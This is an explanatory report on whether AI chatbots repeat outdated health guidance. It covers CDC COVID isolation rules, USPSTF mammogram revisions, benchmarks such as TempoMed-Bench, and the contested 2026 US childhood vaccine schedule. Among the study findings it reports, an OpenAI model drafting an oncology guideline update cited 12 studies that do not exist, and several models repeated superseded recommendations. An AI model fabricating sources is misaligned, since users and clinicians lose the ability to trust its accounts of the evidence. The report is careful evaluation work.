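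On 27 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, the CDC (2021) halved the isolation period to five days, followed by five days of wearing a mask around others. People who still had a fever were to stay home until it ended. On 1 March 2024 the CDC (2024) dropped the fixed period. It now advises people to stay home until their symptoms have been improving, and they have had no fever without medication, for at least 24 hours. For the next five days, it advises precautions such as wearing a mask, keeping their distance or testing.

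The table applies these rules to someone with a mild case whose fever ends two days after symptoms begin and who improves steadily after that.

| CDC guidance from | Days at home | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 10 | Indoor masks where transmission is high, as for everyone |
| December 2021 | 5 | Five days of masks around others |
| March 2024 | 3 | Five days of precautions, which can include a mask |

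The change is even larger for people who test positive but never feel ill. As of September 2021 they had to stay home for ten days, and from that December for five. The 2024 rule, which was still on the CDC's page *Preventing Spread of Respiratory Viruses When You're Sick* in November 2026, doesn't require them to stay home at all, only to take the five days of precautions. Health-care workers follow separate guidance, the CDC's *Viral Respiratory Infections*, last updated on 11 September 2026.

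All of this was advice to the general public, not federal law, despite the "must" in the question. States could set their own periods, and some had shortened theirs before the CDC did.

### What a model with a September 2021 cutoff would have learned

A model with this cutoff would have learned the ten-day rule. That rule was eleven months out of date when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and more than fourteen months out of date when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The rule was revised a second time in March 2024.

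The number of days in an answer suggests where it came from. "Five days, then a mask for five" matches the rule in force from December 2021 to February 2024, so it would be outdated if a model gave it today. "Fourteen days" is more likely an ordinary error, because in September 2021 that was the CDC's standard quarantine for unvaccinated people who had been near an infected person, not the isolation period for people with the virus. "One day" is also an ordinary error, and one that people often make. *Explaining the New CDC Guidance on What To Do*, a 2024 FactCheck.org article, answers readers who thought the new rule meant 24 hours of isolation. The 24 hours begin only once the fever has gone and the other symptoms are improving, which can take a week.

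A chatbot that answered "ten days" in 2023 when asked how long to isolate was out of date on the CDC's advice for mild cases but correct on the World Health Organization's. The May 2023 version of the CDC's *Isolation and Precautions for People with COVID 19* (2023) allowed people with mild cases to stop isolating earlier, though they had to wear a mask through day 10 unless they had two negative tests 48 hours apart. People who had been short of breath still had to isolate through day 10. The WHO was still advising ten days in 2023 for people with symptoms who did not test.

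A model could not have worked out the new rules from facts about the virus, because those facts had barely changed. The FactCheck.org article reports CDC data from November 2022 to May 2023 in which about a third of infected people still carried live virus on day five, and about a tenth on day ten. The CDC said the infectious period had stayed "relatively consistent" as the virus evolved. It changed its advice in 2024 because far fewer people were dying or going to hospital, most people had some immunity, and many never tested anyway. A model that reasoned carefully from the infectious period would probably have kept recommending something close to ten days.

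Some experts also rejected the official guidance at the time. Fortune's *The CDC is under fire for its new quarantine guidelines* quotes the physician Michael Mina, who called the five-day rule "reckless" because it did not require a negative test before leaving isolation. Jerome Adams, a former US surgeon general, advised people not to follow it. Anthony Fauci, then the president's chief medical adviser, defended it as a way to keep essential workers at their jobs. If a chatbot had told a user in 2022 to test before going out, a marker comparing that advice with the CDC's text would have found a discrepancy even though the advice was hardly outdated.

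### Advice that shifted during the pandemic

A model with a September 2021 cutoff was trained on conflicting pandemic rules, because the rules had changed repeatedly by then. Ammari (2025), in *Crisis Messaging Journeys*, studied 275,124 tweets to, from or about the CDC between January 2020 and January 2022. The agency reversed its mask advice in April 2020 and later tied it to local infection levels. Twitter users kept citing the earlier statements to attack the later ones. Training data written in 2021 can therefore repeat advice from February 2020, long after the CDC withdrew it.

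Old pages also stay online. University of Utah Health still hosts its May 2020 instructions, under a warning that some information may have changed. A search-enabled chatbot that retrieves that page may give an outdated answer if it doesn't account for the warning.

In *Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19*, Sosea, Pham and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly pandemic text went out of date. They had crowdworkers label 2,847 tweets from January 2020 to June 2021 with the emotions they saw, such as fear, anger or joy. They then took a version of BERT already adapted to COVID-19 tweets and trained one copy on labelled tweets from the first six months and another on the same number from the last six. They tested both copies on other tweets from the last six months.

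The average F1 score was 0.600 for the copy with early tweets and 0.633 for the copy with late ones. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed emotions and false alarms. The gap varied widely between emotions. For anticipation, the score rose from 0.485 to 0.631, probably because, as Sosea and colleagues suggest, people look forward to particular events, and those had changed. The copy with early tweets did slightly better on disgust.

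The vocabulary of the tweets changed more than the models' scores did. Sosea and colleagues compared word frequencies between months, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Similarity was 0.97 between the first and second months of the pandemic, and 0.63 between the first and eighteenth. "China" and "outbreak" were prominent early in 2020, "lockdown" that spring and "vaccine" by the end of the year. Adding unlabelled tweets from the last six months to the early training data raised the model's score from 0.600 to 0.617, closing about half the gap with the other copy.

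This supports the idea that text from different stages of the pandemic differs. But the task was to recognise emotions, and a model can misread the mood of a tweet about vaccines and still give correct advice about isolation. Much of the drift also reflects news, such as the US election and the wave of infections in India, rather than new norms.

### Two comparisons with official answers

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), a Chinese team, ran the larger of two studies that compared chatbots with official COVID-19 information. For *Potential and Limitations of ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0*, they put 487 questions from the WHO's website to both versions of ChatGPT, each in a fresh conversation. They must have run the tests between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and the paper's publication later that year. Two clinicians scored the answers from 0 to 5 against the WHO's own, without knowing which version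 each came from.

| Average score out of 5 | ChatGPT 3.5 | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.47 | 4.15 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 4.47 |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.56 |
| Clarity | 3.49 | 4.09 |

The two clinicians agreed closely with each other, but both had co-written the paper. As a second check, the researchers used BERT to compare the meaning of each answer with the WHO's. The two versions scored almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.85 out of 1.

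Both versions had the same cutoff, September 2021, so the cutoff can't explain why ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.68 points lower than ChatGPT 4.0 on accuracy. ChatGPT 4.0 fell 0.85 points short of a perfect score, so its cutoff could have lowered its score by at most that much on average. The effect was probably much smaller, because many of the faults Wang and colleagues describe have nothing to do with dates. For example, neither version gave standard doses for COVID-19 drugs, and ChatGPT 4.0 gave only vague advice when a question came from someone afraid of hurting their partner or children.

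The cutoff had its clearest effect on the question "What is the Omicron variant?" Scientists first reported Omicron to the WHO in November 2021, and neither version of ChatGPT could describe it, though ChatGPT 4.0 listed the earlier variants. This was a gap in knowledge rather than an outdated answer, as was ChatGPT's failure in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* to mention Paxlovid, an antiviral available from December 2021.

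The WHO's questions included preventive measures and travel advice, where answers could have been outdated. An average accuracy score doesn't show how many were. Wang and colleagues published the answers and both clinicians' scores in appendices, so another researcher could check which errors match earlier versions of the WHO's advice.

The second study used an outdated answer key. *A Comparative Study of the Accuracy and Readability of Responses* (2025) put 53 questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and two Chinese chatbots, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Baidu's Ernie Bot, in early 2025. The questions and reference answers came from an August 2020 CDC guide. By 2025 the CDC had revised its isolation advice several times, and vaccines, not yet available to the public in August 2020, had been in use for four years.

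The researchers measured accuracy with SimHash, which turns each text into a short numerical fingerprint so that texts with similar wording get similar fingerprints. They also asked 54 people, mostly undergraduates, to rate the answers to five of the questions on several criteria, including consistency with the CDC's answers.

| | Kimi | ChatGPT | Ernie Bot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the 2020 guide (0 to 1) | 0.646 | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.590 |
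| Rated consistency with the CDC (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.15 | 3.96 | 3.67 |

Neither row is much evidence of accuracy. "Stay home for ten days" and "stay home for five days" differ by one word, so they would get nearly the same fingerprint. Where the guidance had changed, a chatbot that repeated the 2020 wording would score higher than one that gave the current rule. Gemini may have come last because its answers were worse, more up to date, or just phrased differently. The study does offer some evidence on readability, finding that all four chatbots wrote at about a first-year university level, which is difficult for health advice meant for everyone.

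### Few recorded answers

Neither study reports what a chatbot told users about how long to isolate after a positive test. Very few published chatbot answers from 2023 or later about masks, quarantine, gatherings or travel tests include the model and the date. Researchers who recorded chatbots' answers about COVID-19 mostly asked about vaccines. KFF, a health-policy organisation, did this with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots that covered vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, but not isolation or masks.

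Chatbots with a September 2021 cutoff probably gave some users the ten-day rule after it had ended, but nobody has shown how often. ChatGPT often advised people to check with health authorities, and those who did would have found the current rule.

Travel advice would have shown more clearly than isolation advice whether models were out of date, because the travel rules were legal requirements with definite end dates. In September 2021 air passengers needed a negative test or proof of recent recovery to enter the United States, and had to wear a mask on the plane. A federal judge struck down the mask requirement in April 2022, and the government dropped the test requirement that June. Isolation advice could depend on severity or symptoms, but a chatbot that still told travellers in 2023 that they needed a test or a mask was giving an outdated answer.

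### When the rule ends but the habit doesn't

Wearing a mask still made sense after the requirement ended. The CDC still lists a well-fitting mask among its precautions for people returning to normal activities, and many people wear one by choice or because an infection would be dangerous for them. In *National COVID-19 trends, November 10*, Ladyzhets (2026) reported that levels of the virus were high for the time of year in much of the United States. In *COVID cases are on the rise* (September 2026), Bartels lists people over 65, pregnant people, children under two and anyone with a weakened immune system among those at particular risk.

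Whether advice about masks is outdated therefore depends on how the model phrases it. "You must wear a mask on the train" states a rule that has ended in most places, but "You may want to wear a mask on the train if you're having chemotherapy" was sensible in 2021 and still is. A tester who only counted mentions of masks would mark both as outdated.

Official advice can also remain in force without becoming common practice, as the title of CIDRAP's *Few people with the flu isolate for the recommended period* suggests. A chatbot that tells someone with a cough to stay home until they improve is stating the CDC's current guidance correctly. If the user had asked whether colleagues would expect them to stay home, the right answer could be different and would depend on the workplace.

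## Do models repeat medical guidelines that have been revised?

Medical bodies often revise their guidance, usually with far less publicity than the COVID-19 isolation rules received. A patient who asks a chatbot about cancer screening may not know that the advice changed last year, and so have no reason to doubt an outdated answer.

### The mammogram question

If a 42-year-old American woman at average risk of breast cancer asks whether the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) recommends a mammogram for her, the correct answer depends on the year she asks.

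| Year of the guidance | Advice for women aged 40 to 49 | Answer for a 42-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | No routine screening, though a woman may decide to start | Not routinely |
| 2016 | Individual decision | It's up to you |
| 2024 | A mammogram every two years | Yes |

Under the 2016 USPSTF guidance, women in their forties could start screening if they valued the possible benefits more than the possible harms. USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) instead recommends that they have a mammogram every two years, as was already advised from 50 to 74. It doesn't cover women at especially high risk, such as those with a BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene variant.

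The outdated answer for this woman is therefore that the decision is hers, not "no". People often shorten the 2016 guidance to "start at 50", and a model that learned the short version might tell her to wait eight years, which the Task Force did not advise in 2016 either. Asking about a 52-year-old would not test whether a model had learned the revision, because the 2016 and 2024 guidance give the same answer at that age.

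The Task Force commissioned computer simulations to estimate the effects of starting earlier. For every 1,000 women screened over a lifetime, starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent 1.3 more deaths from breast cancer, or 1.8 more among Black women. It would also produce about 60% more false alarms and detect about two more cancers per 1,000 women that would never have harmed them. An outdated answer would make no difference to most women, but a few could die because of it.

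The Task Force could revise its recommendation again. It gained eight new members in September 2026, according to the US health department's press release *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (HHS, 2026). *When should you get a mammogram?* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that different health groups recommend starting at 40, 45 or 50, which is why the woman's question names the Task Force.

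### 512 questions whose answers changed

Measuring how often models fall behind requires more than one revision. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) assembled 512 questions whose answers had changed, drawn from systematic reviews published by the organisation Cochrane. Each review gathers and weighs the research on one medical question, and Cochrane updates many of them, so the same question can have several dated answers. The reviews are not guidelines, but the panels that write guidelines rely on reviews like these.

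The researchers downloaded the summaries of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the label had changed for 512 of them. Two people, one of them a physician, checked and corrected all 512.

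One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for larger and better studies, so the label was "not enough information". By 2019 they had concluded that antibiotics may reduce the risk, though perhaps only a little, and the label became "supported".

Eight models chose a label for each question without consulting any sources. Vladika and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once against the old labels and once against the latest ones. A higher score against the old labels suggests the model's knowledge is closer to the earlier reviews. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the three labels.

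| Model | Score with old labels | Score with latest labels | Difference | Answers matching the old label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | +7.4 | 32.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | +3.9 | 32.0% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 | 38.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | −1.7 | 40.6% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | −2.8 | 37.3% |
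| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | −4.8 | 35.4% |

Six of the eight models scored higher with the old labels, although Mistral's difference was negligible. Extra training on biomedical papers did not reverse the pattern for BioMistral and PMC-LLaMA.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the models did little better than guessing. A model that picked labels at random would score about 33 with either answer key and match the old label a third of the time, and every score in the table is between 26 and 37. On the full set of 16,501 questions, most of which had no changed answer, the scores were somewhat higher, at 37 to 46.

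A model's tendency to favor certain answers can also affect the difference between the two scores. "Supported" is the correct label for 152 questions in the old key and 221 in the latest one, while "not enough information" falls from 237 to 160. A model that tends to answer "supported" will therefore look up to date, and one that tends to answer "not enough information" will look outdated, whatever they learned in training. This could account for some of Llama's lead.

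The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that reliance on old research was the most common reason for a wrong label. Some models cited decade-old Cochrane reviews. The team also searched OLMo's public training data for each review's title, and older reviews appeared more often because they had had longer to spread across the web. Cheng and colleagues found the same imbalance in copies of Wikipedia. Most of the latest labels predate the models' training cutoffs, so the cutoffs explain little here.

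### Current guidelines and past ones

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on guidelines themselves in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected successive versions of guidelines that the same professional body had issued on the same topic, and had AI models turn 721 differences between versions into multiple-choice questions. Each question in the resulting test, TempoMed-Bench, offers the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible options that match neither, and "I don't know".

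The table gives the results for five of the 14 models when the question asked about the current guideline. The remaining responses were invalid.

| Model | Current | Old | Neither | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |

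In all 14 models, the old recommendation accounted for more than half of the wrong choices, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give a third. GPT-5 chose it about five times as often as the other two wrong options combined. The models may have chosen it more often partly because it is more convincing, since a committee of doctors once endorsed it, while an AI model wrote the other two.

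Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to ask what an earlier version of the guideline had recommended. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on current versions. This seems to contradict the results of Vladika and colleagues, who found that models mostly did better with the old answers.

The two tests score the old recommendation differently, however. Vladika and colleagues asked undated questions and treated a match with the old label as a sign of outdated knowledge. In the second part of TempoMed-Bench, the old recommendation is the correct answer, so a model that gives the current advice gets the question wrong. A hypothetical model that ignored the year and picked the current recommendation in 70 questions out of 100 and the old one in 15 would score 70% on current guidelines and 15% on past ones, about a fifth as much. That would be a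 serious flaw for a researcher judging a treatment decision from 2018, but not for a patient who wants today's advice.

In their questions, Guan and colleagues named the guideline and the year of its latest version, which points the model toward the newest recommendation. Patients rarely include these details, so the models may give old advice more often in everyday use than the table suggests.

The studies agree that models are less accurate on recent medicine than on older medicine. In Vladika and colleagues' data, the models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, instead of dropping sharply at the training cutoff.

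The models also did poorly at identifying when a recommendation had changed. Guan and colleagues presented the old and new versions of a recommendation and asked, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether each version was correct. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new in the right year in only about 4% of cases. In 78%, its answers followed no coherent pattern from one year to the next.

Search tools did not reliably help. GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose by 5.6 percentage points with one set of research tools and fell by 3.2 with another. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose or fell by about one point. In one failure the researchers examined, the model had retrieved both the right guideline and web pages that conflicted with it.

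### When the model can read the revision

Even a search that returns only the right guideline may not be enough. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, started from the guidelines that Guan and colleagues had collected and identified 1,709 recommendations that had changed. They designed three versions of the task:

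| Version | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | The old recommendation, its year and evidence from the new guideline | Update the recommendation |
| Old recommendation only | The old recommendation and its year | Give the current recommendation |
| Closed-book | The clinical topic | Give the current recommendation |

The last two versions depend on what the model learned in training, and the middle one adds an old recommendation that might mislead the model. The study's main results come from the full-evidence version, so they measure how well a model applies a revision it can read, not whether it had already learned of the revision in training.

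GPT-5 graded the responses on three criteria. The first was whether a response reflected the change at all, the second whether it was clinically correct, and the third whether it included every clinically important part of the revision. Here are five of the 14 models:

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
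| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The answer "start at 40" would reflect the 2024 change to the mammogram guidance but omit the two-year interval and the upper age of 74. An incomplete answer like this is not necessarily wrong. Two surgeons graded 300 responses and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately overrepresented certain kinds of revision, so these proportions don't apply to the whole test.

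Most of the incomplete answers were not outdated. Zeng and colleagues looked most closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model. About 41% of its answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept advice that the new guideline had withdrawn or replaced, and 4.5% combined incompatible parts of the old and new versions. More often the model made ordinary errors in reading and summarising: it omitted a condition, got the strength of the recommendation wrong or applied it to the wrong group of patients.

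Models repeated old advice most often when a revision changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7% of cases, compared with 3.0% when the guideline added something new). That makes sense, because such a revision may change only one word, as from "doctors may offer" to "doctors should offer". The 2024 mammogram revision was largely a change of this type.

Explicitly telling Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation reduced the share of answers that kept old advice from 5.9% to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of complete answers hardly changed.

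GPT-5 helped build and grade the test, which could have introduced unnoticed errors. But when GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's responses, the gap between how often they reflected a change and how often they included all of it was almost the same, at 31 percentage points instead of 32. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model tested, but about one in twelve of its own answers was clinically incorrect when the prompt included the new evidence. The 14 models tested did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models.

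### Old habits in new training data

A model can also depart from a guideline because doctors do. In *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center trained a version of Meta's LLaMA on nearly 500,000 patient messages and the staff's replies, written between January 2022 and February 2023. They then compared how their models and ChatGPT replied to ten typical messages.

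One patient was about to travel to Mexico and wanted pills in case of diarrhoea. The real doctor prescribed the antibiotic azithromycin, which the CDC's 2024 travel-health handbook recommends as an alternative to fluoroquinolones, another group of antibiotics. The drug in one of the generated replies was ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the training messages. Some doctors had recommended antibiotics that were not in the guidelines, and some patients had asked for a particular drug because they had taken it before or were allergic to azithromycin. The model could have learned to suggest ciprofloxacin from such exchanges without learning the reasons behind them. The case shows that recent training data can contain advice that current guidelines don't support. It isn't a clear case of an outdated answer, though, since calling azithromycin an alternative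 does not rule out the other drugs.

ChatGPT's failure to mention Paxlovid may have had a different cause. A patient who had just tested positive for COVID-19 asked what else might help, and the real doctor asked when the symptoms had started, because that determines who can take the drug. The researchers tentatively suggest that ChatGPT left Paxlovid out because the drug became available only after the model's training cutoff. Newer training data would probably correct that omission, but not necessarily the choice of ciprofloxacin, because newer messages would reflect doctors' habits too.

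### Drafting the next guideline

Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, gave models the harder task of working out what a revision should contain before it came out. They used the 2021 Onkopedia guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. Onkopedia is the guideline website of the cancer specialists' societies in German-speaking countries. In August 2025 they gave the guideline to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, both with web search, and asked them to propose updates. The official revision did not appear until that October, so the models could not look it up.

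Two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in the official revision. The OpenAI model anticipated 40% of them and Gemini 36.7%, with partial matches counted as half. The OpenAI model got all three changes to disease classification, but both models missed all four changes on radiotherapy.

The 2021 guideline was still the official one in August, so a model that missed a change in this test was not giving an outdated answer. The models had to predict a committee's decisions, and it's hard to say whether 40% is poor without a group of doctors attempting the same task.

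Many of the drafts' mistakes were the opposite of outdated advice, because the models tended to treat early or modest results as reasons to change practice at once. For example, they predicted that a newer drug combination would replace the standard chemotherapy, but the committee kept both as options. They also described drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the standard of care in a guideline meant for German-speaking countries. This is an ordinary confusion of jurisdictions, like the one in the example of lead limits for factory workers. The OpenAI model also cited 12 studies that do not exist.

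Using web search, the OpenAI model found three of the 26 publications that the committee newly cited, and Gemini found one. About a fifth of the sources that each model cited were news reports.

### Studies with better results

In some tests, older chatbots mostly agreed with guidelines. In 2023, Beck, Kuhner and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT for the key messages of the European Resuscitation Council's 2021 guidelines (*Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI chatbots*, 2024). They judged 77% of ChatGPT-3.5's statements and 84% of ChatGPT-4's to be fully in line with the text. But ChatGPT-3.5 left out 123 of the guidelines' 172 key messages, and ChatGPT-4 left out 132.

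In *AI-Driven Patient Education in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Acharya, Alba and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots about diet and lifestyle for people with kidney disease. For 15 questions drawn from one set of guidelines, kidney specialists rated 13 to 15 of each chatbot's answers as accurate. They found no misleading answers to another 20 questions, which were put to four chatbots in November 2023.

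These results are reassuring about routine medical questions, but neither team specifically sought questions whose answers had changed. The resuscitation guidelines came out in March 2021, six months before ChatGPT-3.5's cutoff, and were still in force when Beck and colleagues ran their test. Two of the three guidelines behind the first 15 kidney questions date from 2012 and 2013. A chatbot could do well on both tests and still be wrong about most of the recent revisions. Most of the errors Beck and colleagues describe were also ordinary, such as giving the adult ratio of chest compressions to rescue breaths for children as well.

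One result in the kidney study may reflect older guidance. All four chatbots gave advice on protein intake that differed from the 2020 nutrition guideline, although the specialists found nothing misleading in their answers. The chatbots may have learned their figures from an earlier edition, another organisation's guideline or general nutrition advice. Comparing the figures with the earlier edition would be the first step in finding out which.

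## What counts as current guidance when health authorities disagree?

An answer can be judged outdated only against current guidance. For mammograms, naming the Task Force was enough to identify that guidance. Current guidance is harder to identify for childhood vaccination in the United States because, since 2025, the federal government and the main doctors' organisations have given parents different advice and have been in court over whether the federal changes were lawful.

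### How the federal advice changed

For about thirty years, the United States had, in practice, one vaccine schedule. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), reviewed the data and advised the CDC. From the mid-1990s, it developed its recommendations jointly with the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for children's doctors. James Campbell, who chairs the AAP's infectious-disease committee, gives this history in *‘Chaos in communication’*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

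The arrangement broke down after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary in February 2025. In May he announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children. In June he dismissed every member of ACIP and appointed replacements, some of them prominent vaccine sceptics (Brown, *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, 2026). In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of immunizations it recommends for children from 17 to 11 (CBS News, *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*). It stopped recommending that every child be vaccinated against influenza, rotavirus, hepatitis A or meningococcal disease (FactCheck.org, *The Facts on the Vaccines the CDC No Longer Recommends*, 2026).

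The AAP and other groups sued, arguing that the health department (HHS) had changed both the panel and the schedule in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in mid-March 2026, as reported in Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). Such an injunction is temporary, and one condition for granting it is that the side asking seems likely to win. The ruling halted the new schedule and kept Kennedy's appointees off the panel. The title of CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* indicates that in June the panel still had too few members to vote.

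HHS appealed, and in August President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and asked parents and doctors to space out the rest, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The order also told a federal task force to plan a new schedule. On 5 October, reports said that New York and Vermont had joined more than a dozen other states in a separate suit, and the appeals court heard the HHS case the next day (the website Viral Truths collects reports of both). So by October 2026 the federal position consisted of a schedule that a judge had halted, a presidential order for a similar one, and a plan that officials were still drafting.

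### What "shared clinical decision making" means

The January schedule moved the flu vaccine into a category called shared clinical decision making, but did not advise parents against the vaccine. When the CDC recommends a vaccine routinely, a child gets it by default unless there is a medical reason not to. Under shared clinical decision making there is no default, and the parent and doctor decide together for each child. The CDC recommends a third group of vaccines only for people at particular risk, such as travellers to a country with chikungunya.

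The CDC used this category before the dispute, for example for HPV vaccination between the ages of 27 and 45, when most people would gain little. Campbell calls it a "lesser level" of recommendation and objects that the name suggests doctors previously didn't consult parents: "Nobody's holding people down and vaccinating them." During the summer, HHS asked for public comment on the recommendation categories, and many of its questions were about this one.

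A chatbot that tells a parent "the CDC now advises against flu shots for children" has made an ordinary error, because the CDC never gave that advice. The CDC's change to its flu-shot guidance is roughly the reverse of the 2024 mammogram revision.

### What doctors and states recommend instead

The AAP publishes its own schedule, which still recommends the flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A and B and meningococcal vaccines for all children. Some states have also stopped relying on the CDC. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue joint vaccine advice. Brown interviewed a Massachusetts paediatrician, John Snyder, who used the CDC's website for thirty years to reassure worried families but no longer trusts it. Some of Snyder's colleagues elsewhere now write their own material.

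Florida officials, by contrast, announced in 2025 that they wanted to end vaccine mandates. State mandates set which vaccines a child needs to attend school, and a change in the CDC's recommended schedule does not by itself alter them. A parent who asks which vaccines are "required" therefore needs a different answer from one who asks which are "recommended," and the answer about requirements depends on the state.

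### The reasons on each side

HHS said the January change was mainly meant to expand "parental choice" and bring the American schedule closer to those of certain other rich countries, such as Denmark. In a press release quoted by Mediaite's *Not The Onion*, it also promised that insurers and public programmes would keep paying for the vaccines.

The government has also raised doubts about vaccine safety. On its page *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC now argues that studies have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, and that federal agencies used to deny one to prevent vaccine hesitancy. The page announces an HHS assessment of autism's causes, including possible links. But no study can rule out every conceivable effect, and large studies have found no link. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, August 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research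 had not yet produced evidence of a link.

In the NPR interview *dot Gov ’26*, the physician Céline Gounder answers the two main reasons for the change. Gounder notes that no new evidence on safety or effectiveness prompted it, and that Denmark has universal health care, national disease registries and paid sick leave, which the United States lacks. A country that finds and treats infections early takes less risk by vaccinating fewer people. Bill Cassidy, the Republican doctor who chairs the Senate health committee and voted to confirm Kennedy, complained of "no scientific input on safety risks and little transparency" in a post quoted in Axios' *Vitals*. When the August order came, the AAP objected that it had no scientific backing and would create unnecessary hurdles for parents, according to TPR's *Trump order scales back childhood vaccines, drawing pediatricians’ opposition* (2026).

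Neither "parental choice" nor the comparison with Denmark depends on new information about the vaccines. As with the 2024 isolation rule, a model could not have predicted the change from medical evidence. The critics have a much stronger case on the evidence, but that does not change what the federal government officially recommends.

### The same answer about a flu shot

Suppose a parent asks whether a healthy six-year-old should have a flu vaccine this year, and a chatbot answers, "Yes, every child should have one each year." The table shows how well that answer matches each schedule.

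| When the parent asks | CDC | AAP | The answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Every child | Every child | Correct by both |
| February 2026 | Parent and doctor decide | Every child | Outdated by the CDC's schedule, correct by the AAP's |
| April 2026 | A judge has halted the January schedule | Every child | Correct by the AAP's, and by the CDC's if the earlier advice is back in force |
| September 2026 | The halt is under appeal, and the president has ordered a shorter list | Every child | Correct by the AAP's, in dispute for the CDC's |

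An answer that was wrong when given can also match later guidance. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that it asked an AI system for a catch-up vaccination schedule for a six-year-old. The system listed the flu vaccine as optional, which the hospital counted as a mistake. The exercise is undated, but it probably took place before the federal changes of 2025, because the hospital also faulted the system for leaving out the COVID-19 vaccine. In February 2026, "optional" would have been a fair summary of the CDC's advice, but only by luck. The system also lacked information about two newer pneumococcal vaccines, which is a clearer case of outdated knowledge.

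The training data for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 may include only part of this sequence, because the models' stated cutoffs fall between the January schedule and the August order. The data might also cover the January cut better than the injunction, which websites had less time to write about.

### What chatbots did

The White House launched a chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026 and promised "simple answers only from official government sources". It uses Google's AI and draws on more than 29,000 such sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). On the same day, Kennedy told a health summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

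Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. It got some right and some wrong. The score for a chatbot like this depends heavily on which sources the grader treats as correct. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, so it could report the CDC's page on autism accurately and still mislead a parent about the evidence. Searching for a newer page would not help, because that page is the agency's current one.

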